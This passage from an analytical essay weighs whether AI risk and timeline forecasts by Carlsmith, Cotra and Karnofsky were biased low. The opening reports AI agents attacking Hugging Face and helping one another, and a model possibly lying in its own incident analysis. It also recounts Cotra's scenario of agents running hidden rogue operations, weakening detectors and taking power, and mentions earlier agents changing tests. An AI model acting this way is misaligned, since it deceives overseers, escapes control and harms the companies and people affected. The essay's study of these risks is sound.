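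Relying on AI for analysis also limits such investigations. The newsletter Platformer quotes the investigators as saying they couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis. They hadn't noticed it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

New laws could require more than companies offer voluntarily. thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes two bills in the American Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the 15-page AI Kill Switch Act. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face attack. Introducing a bill shows that legislators noticed the warning, but the bill constrains nobody until it passes. Carlsmith's comparison was with climate change, which was still getting worse when he wrote, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the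 1980s.

He also expected warnings to become rarer as models improve, even if nobody solves the underlying problem, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts people will catch. Cotra shares this fear. On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* page, she says the attack may be "the clearest warning shot we ever get". In her post, she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That earlier cheating mostly involved a single agent changing a test or opening a forbidden file.

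Her 50 percent is a comparison of how severe incidents are, not the probability of a takeover. She thinks the best agents will probably be able to set up and maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company by about February 2027. The operation could draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to the agents, they might gain control of its research, and then real power through governments and armies that depended on its AI.

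Cotra's claim about hidden operations can soon be checked. An earlier METR assessment covered agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It found that agents could plausibly start small rogue operations but not protect them well against people trying to shut them down, according to URIBurner's machine-written summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. The later steps in Cotra's account are much more speculative. They require agents that want to keep power for a long time, and she herself says the July agents weren't trying very hard to play a long game.

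The evidence on the fifth premise is therefore mixed. OpenAI was slower to notice than someone relying on correction would have hoped, even though the agents made little effort to hide from people. But the agents were easy to shut out once Hugging Face acted, and nobody has yet had to stop AI systems that were determined to stay in control.

### What still rests on argument

The sixth premise, that permanently losing power would be an existential catastrophe, has no direct evidence. People could confirm it only after it was too late to act. Carlsmith wasn't convinced by the hope that any sufficiently intelligent system would come to share good values. He gave the example of a program that plays chess to lose. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but wouldn't lead it to see that it ought to win. He took other hopes more seriously, such as that the AI systems might be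 conscious and happy, but did not examine them closely. The July agents' willingness to make sacrifices for one another hardly bears on the question, since they were helping one another attack a company.

The first two premises now have strong evidence behind them. The evidence is real but mixed for the third premise and for the part of the fourth about whether AI systems will seek power at all. The claims that the damage will pass a trillion dollars, and that people would then lose control permanently, are still supported mostly by argument.

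## What the revisions imply for moderate estimates of AI risk

Little evidence bears directly on whether AI will end in catastrophe, so some critics of moderate risk estimates, roughly those between 5 and 20 percent, argue from the record of the people who made them. Their argument has four premises:

1. The authors of the 2020–2021 reports have mostly revised towards earlier dates and higher risk.
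2. Events have outrun even the revised dates.
3. The original errors share a cause, which is pressure to produce numbers that sound reasonable.
4. The same pressure still holds down today's moderate estimates.

If all four are true, people with moderate estimates should raise them now, without waiting for more evidence.

Yudkowsky's December 2025 post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, states this view most fully, though not step by step. He accused Open Philanthropy, and much of the effective altruism movement around it, of using invalid reasoning to reach both its timelines and its estimates of the chance of ruin. He treated a median timeline of more than 30 years and a risk below 10 percent as the same kind of error. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of the thread, he explained these errors by saying that the staff were earnest but had failed at the hard problem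 of forming beliefs unaffected by "what plays well with our funders and friends".

### Do the revisions all point one way?

The forecast dates have mostly moved earlier, but the risk estimates show much less of a pattern. Carlsmith raised his, while Karnofsky seems to have lowered his. In August 2022 Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover "under 10% or over 90%", according to a passage that another participant quoted. In December 2025 he confirmed that this had been his view for most of the period in dispute, and added that the top of the range would now be lower, perhaps around 50 percent. The range describes opinions he finds reasonable, not his own probability, but if the bottom is still 10 percent, the midpoint has fallen from 50 to 30 percent. During the same years, he moved his forecast for transformative AI almost three decades earlier.

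Some people had to move their dates later. Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, recalled that in 2017 a couple of leading AI safety researchers argued that powerful AI was about five years away. He thinks they were right about the importance of scaling up AI systems, but that their date was obviously too early. Karnofsky had also said, in reply to Yudkowsky's earlier criticism, that Cotra's report lengthened his timelines by showing him weaknesses in some arguments for early dates.

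Views on the speed of the transition have shifted too. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* examines Yudkowsky's record and discusses fast take-off, the idea that AI would advance very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A number of people became significantly more sympathetic to the idea of a slower take-off after other writers published arguments for it. A slower take-off usually leaves more time to correct mistakes, so these people had a reason to lower their estimates of risk.

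More cases may follow soon. A commenter cited the essay *Situational Awareness*, which forecasts AGI by 2027. If such forecasts prove too early, anyone who infers bias from the direction of revisions will have to conclude that these forecasters were biased too.

### Did events outrun the revised dates?

The forecast dates can't yet have been proved too late, because transformative AI has not arrived and Cotra's 2022 median is still 14 years away. A commenter called titotal similarly objected to Yudkowsky's use of the word "bad", because neither AGI nor the ruin Yudkowsky fears has happened.

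Progress has outrun some but not all of the authors' other forecasts. When Cotra scored her predictions for 2025, she found that she had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. A few months later she decided that her January 2026 forecasts for software engineering had been too conservative.

Many informed people now expect transformative AI sooner than Cotra did in 2022, and the critics could point to that instead. The shift needs explaining, because time passing without transformative AI should move a forecast later. Cotra's 2020 forecast gave at most a 5 percent chance that it would arrive by the end of 2026. If she had learned only that it hadn't arrived by then, her median would have moved from 2050 to about 2053.

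### Did the errors share a cause?

A reader of Alexander's retrospective made a careful case that social pressure influenced the revisions. Cotra and Carlsmith both revised in the direction opinion around them was moving, and Cotra attributed most of her change to thinking and conversation. The reader saw no obvious reason why thinking longer would lead in that direction, and suspected that if Cotra had used the right figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded sensible. The reader did not accuse anyone of deceit, and conceded that both revised before the largest shift in opinion, which came with ChatGPT.

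Alexander replied that only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra wrote, so she had little freedom to choose. He added that anyone can raise this suspicion about any claim. The reader answered that her 2022 update changed several other inputs, so a reasonable version of the model could have given earlier dates in 2020. Both points seem right, because her reliance on that study explains most of the largest error measured since, but she had plenty of room for judgement elsewhere.

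Pressure from friends might well have produced an earlier date than the 2050 in Cotra's report. MacAskill's impression is that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than that. Ord described an exercise he ran in 2017 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which eight people each drew a probability curve for when AGI would arrive, without seeing the others'. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle value was 2034.

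Rohin Shah, who evidently wrote a long reply in the thread, said that Open Philanthropy tried hard not to influence the researchers it paid. When he worked at a Berkeley research centre that it funded, he asked an Open Philanthropy staff member what they believed about some question. He was frustrated when they refused to tell him because they didn't want grantees to adopt the funder's opinions.

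Shah also anticipated the charge that Open Philanthropy held back Davidson's 2023 report, which gave earlier dates, until ChatGPT had made such dates respectable. The report came out two months after ChatGPT. Shah argued that for the charge to be true, a large dysfunctional organisation would have had to notice the change in mood, change its strategy, tell its staff, and revive and polish a suppressed report, all within those two months. An engineer on the project confirmed that the report was basically finished well before ChatGPT came out.

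Other recollections in the thread support the critics. One participant said that, according to Open Philanthropy's report on a grant to Yudkowsky's institute, it had considered giving between $500,000 and $1.5 million and chose the lower figure because of the signal a larger one would send. Another recalled attending a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated more or less as senior advisers. The speakers took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality because they feared others would decide AI was worth building and ignore the danger. If this was common, people gave later dates in public than in private for strategic reasons rather than because early dates sounded foolish.

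Yudkowsky places more blame on those who select and reward people for their opinions than on the people who hold them. A funder can get a comfortable answer by hiring someone who already believes it, so his charge doesn't require anyone to have felt pressure. Accounts of honest staff don't answer this. But the charge fits poorly with the recollection of another participant, evidently Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, that many staff at the time had median timelines under 30 years and put the risk above 10 percent. Social pressure probably had some effect on the published numbers, but nobody has shown that it was the main cause or measured the size of its effect.

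### What a consistent forecaster can expect

In 2023 Carlsmith examined how estimates of AI risk should change as evidence comes in. To be consistent, forecasters should raise their estimate now if the probability-weighted average of their possible future estimates is higher.

But a rise can still be likely. In Carlsmith's example, someone gives an 80 percent chance that a future model, which he called GPT-6, will be "scary smart". They put the chance of doom at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't. Their estimate today should be:

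0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

This estimate has an 80 percent chance of rising by 8 points and a 20 percent chance of falling by 32. Weighted by probability, the rise and the fall are both 6.4 points, so the expected change is zero.

Carlsmith thought that people go wrong because they don't imagine the frightening case vividly enough. Suppose the same person, thinking about the future model only in the abstract, puts doom at 20 percent if it is scary smart. Their estimate today is then 18 percent, and it jumps to 50 when the model arrives and alarms them. Carlsmith showed the inconsistency with a bet. Before the model arrives, this person would agree to sell for $30, if it turns out scary smart, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, since they expect the ticket to be worth $20. When the time comes they value it at $50 and have to sell it for $30. (He set aside the problem of collecting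 the winnings.)

The rule about averages also limits how likely a large rise can be. If someone whose estimate is 5 percent saw a 60 percent chance of it later reaching 10 percent, the average of their possible future estimates would be at least 6 percent, even if the estimate fell to zero in every other case. So an estimate can have at most a 50 percent chance of ever doubling and a 10 percent chance of ever rising tenfold.

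| Estimate today | Highest consistent chance of ever reaching 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 5% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 10% | – | 50% | 20% |

This limit is a serious problem for people who are nearly sure that AI is safe. Carlsmith applied it to a figure of Thorstad's, one in five million. Someone with that estimate can give at most a one-in-10,000 chance to ever seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 0.2 percent. (Thorstad, he noted, doubts that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense.) People who are nearly sure of doom face the same limit. Someone at 99.99 percent can give at most a 1 percent chance to ever falling to 99 percent. But someone at 10 percent can consistently think it quite possible that they will one day be at 20 percent.

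Carlsmith thought that people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already believe, so someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should expect to become less worried. He doubted that he would have predicted in 2021 that his own worry would decrease. But he described an exception from the researcher Katja Grace. A boat is travelling down a river with an 80 percent chance of a waterfall ahead, and a tenth of such waterfalls are big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign saying so. They will probably see no sign, which will raise their estimate to 10 percent, even though they will probably survive.

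The risk estimate in Carlsmith's 2021 report would have risen from 5 to about 8 percent as the arrival of dangerous systems became certain, even if nothing else changed. His upward revision was therefore predictable and is not a sign of bias. The part of the rise above 8 percent needs another explanation.

### What three colleagues' revisions can show

The same limit applies to the revisions the critics cite.

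| Estimate | Change | Highest chance a consistent forecaster could have given it |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, transformative AI by 2036 | 15% to 35% | 43% |
| Carlsmith, catastrophe by 2070 | 5% to more than 10% | 50% |
| Karnofsky, transformative AI by 2036 | 10% to more than 50% | 20% |

Karnofsky's original figure was "at least 10 percent", so his limit would be 40 percent if he privately believed 20.

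If the three had worked independently, the chance of all these rises would be at most about 4 percent, and we would have good reason to think something was wrong with the original estimates. But they drew on one another's work, and Kokotajlo influenced at least two of them. If the same news and arguments moved all three, the chance could be as high as 20 percent, the lowest of the individual limits. Critics also picked these cases after seeing how they turned out. The revisions therefore count as closer to one case than to three, but they are still some evidence that the original numbers were too low even by the authors' own standards, which Carlsmith accepts about his.

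The revisions are weaker evidence about the next revision. After a forecaster fully corrects a mistake, the new estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Further revisions in the same direction are predictable only if the correction was partial, as Cotra suspected of the changes to her dates. For risk, there is only one upward revision to judge from. If Carlsmith's increase from 5 to just over 10 percent was only half the correction needed, the full correction would bring his estimate to about 15 percent, which is still moderate.

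Carlsmith advised people to ignore how changing an estimate makes their past selves look. Someone who finds that an old estimate was far too low should move straight to their best current one, even if their old numbers implied that they would almost certainly never reach it.

### Errors about timing and errors about danger

Yudkowsky treats late dates and low risk as parts of one mistake, but people combine them in many ways.

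| Forecaster | When | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Median of 2034 for AGI, given in 2017 | 10% from AI over the coming century |
| Karnofsky, 2021–2022 | Median of 2060 for transformative AI | Little sympathy for odds under 10% or over 90% |
| Karnofsky, 2025 | More likely than not by about 2031 | Top of that range nearer 50% |
| Shah, 2025 | "Nobody knows" | About 10% still seems fine |

Ord thinks the 2017 dates have held up well. If he is right, his 10 percent estimate can't have come from expecting AI too late.

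An error about timing can still affect a risk estimate, mainly because early arrival leaves less time to make AI safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI arriving before 2040 has a 15 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and AI arriving later has an 8 percent chance. Someone who raises the probability of early arrival from 30 to 70 percent should then raise their estimate of the risk from about 10 to 13 percent. Even if all the danger came from early arrival, the same change would raise a 10 percent estimate only to 23 percent. A larger increase would require evidence about the danger itself, for example that AI will speed up its own development so much that nobody can respond to warnings.

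Shah still finds about 10 percent reasonable because he thinks people have learned little of that kind. He wrote this in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so his reason is weaker now. But moving from 10 to 30 percent requires evidence that is almost four times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. The July attack is probably weaker evidence than that, because we should also expect early failures by systems that people can still stop if people go on to fix the problem. If the attack were one and a half times as likely when AI is heading for catastrophe, it would raise a 10 percent estimate to about 14 percent.

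Another participant in the thread considered people who put the risk at only about 10 percent "biased beyond hope", and said that the predictions in Carlsmith's report had turned out a lot worse than those in Cotra's. That comparison is premature because no measurement has yet tested Carlsmith's probability that people will lose control for good, whereas measurements have shown that several of Cotra's inputs were wrong.

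### Whether the forecasts mattered to decisions

Yudkowsky complained mainly about money. He compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who, just as people start to listen to a warning, tells them that the ship has a 10 percent chance of going down within a week. On this view, a concession such as "at least 10 percent by 2036" did harm because it sounded responsible and kept people from acting on the danger.

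Shlegeris replied that he thought most of the funder's AI safety money supported work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's thresholds, because staff believed they could do more good in those cases. On that reasoning, the funder's median timeline hardly matters to its choice of grants. In a hypothetical case where short timelines have a 20 percent chance, but a grant does ten times as much good if timelines are short, about 70 percent of the grant's expected benefit comes from the short timelines.

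Karnofsky defended making decisions on mediocre forecasts by comparing himself to a trader, who has to decide whether to buy a share and how to limit losses but doesn't need a full set of probabilities for its future price. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse. Many of them wanted more money for technical research and less for policy, and some wanted grants to go out as fast as possible. He wouldn't want more of that attitude even if AGI were a year away.

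These replies didn't satisfy Yudkowsky. He thought that money given "just in case" tended to produce papers that did more harm than good, and that ChatGPT, not Open Philanthropy, had made people take the danger seriously. Shlegeris admitted that he had given evidence for only some of his claims, and Karnofsky was judging his own work. Settling the dispute would require going through the grants one by one, which nobody in the thread did.

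Karnofsky's defence works better for some decisions than for others. A 10 percent risk easily justifies funding research, but it may not justify a measure with serious downsides, such as a long halt to AI development. Suppose a halt would cut the risk by a third, and someone considers its downsides as bad as a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. If the risk is 10 percent, the halt removes only about 3 percentage points, too little to justify it. If the risk is 30 percent, the halt removes 10 points and is worth it. The difference between a moderate and a high estimate matters most for decisions of this kind, which governments and AI companies face more than a funder does.

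### What is left of the moderate view

How much of the moderate view survives depends on why the authors revised.

| Why the authors revised | A median in the 2040s or later | A risk of about 10% | Funding safety work on a modest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| They responded properly to news | Defensible for tenfold economic growth, less so for AGI | Survives | Survives |
| They had made mistakes, mainly about dates | Needs new support, since the old inputs were wrong | Survives, perhaps a few points higher | Survives |
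| They had leaned towards numbers that sounded reasonable | Doubtful | Probably too low, by an unknown amount | Survives, but may be far too little |

Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 percent is hard to defend on any of the three readings. He abandoned it within about a year, and his own consistency check is evidence against it regardless of what caused it. An estimate of around 10 percent is hard to defend only if bias was the main cause and is still present.

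Even if we know that an estimate is too low, we don't know how much to raise it. An estimate of 10 percent would be too low whether the true risk was 15 percent or 80 percent. Yudkowsky's conclusion that ruin is nearly certain depends on his separate arguments about how hard AI is to control, and the revisions add almost nothing to those arguments.
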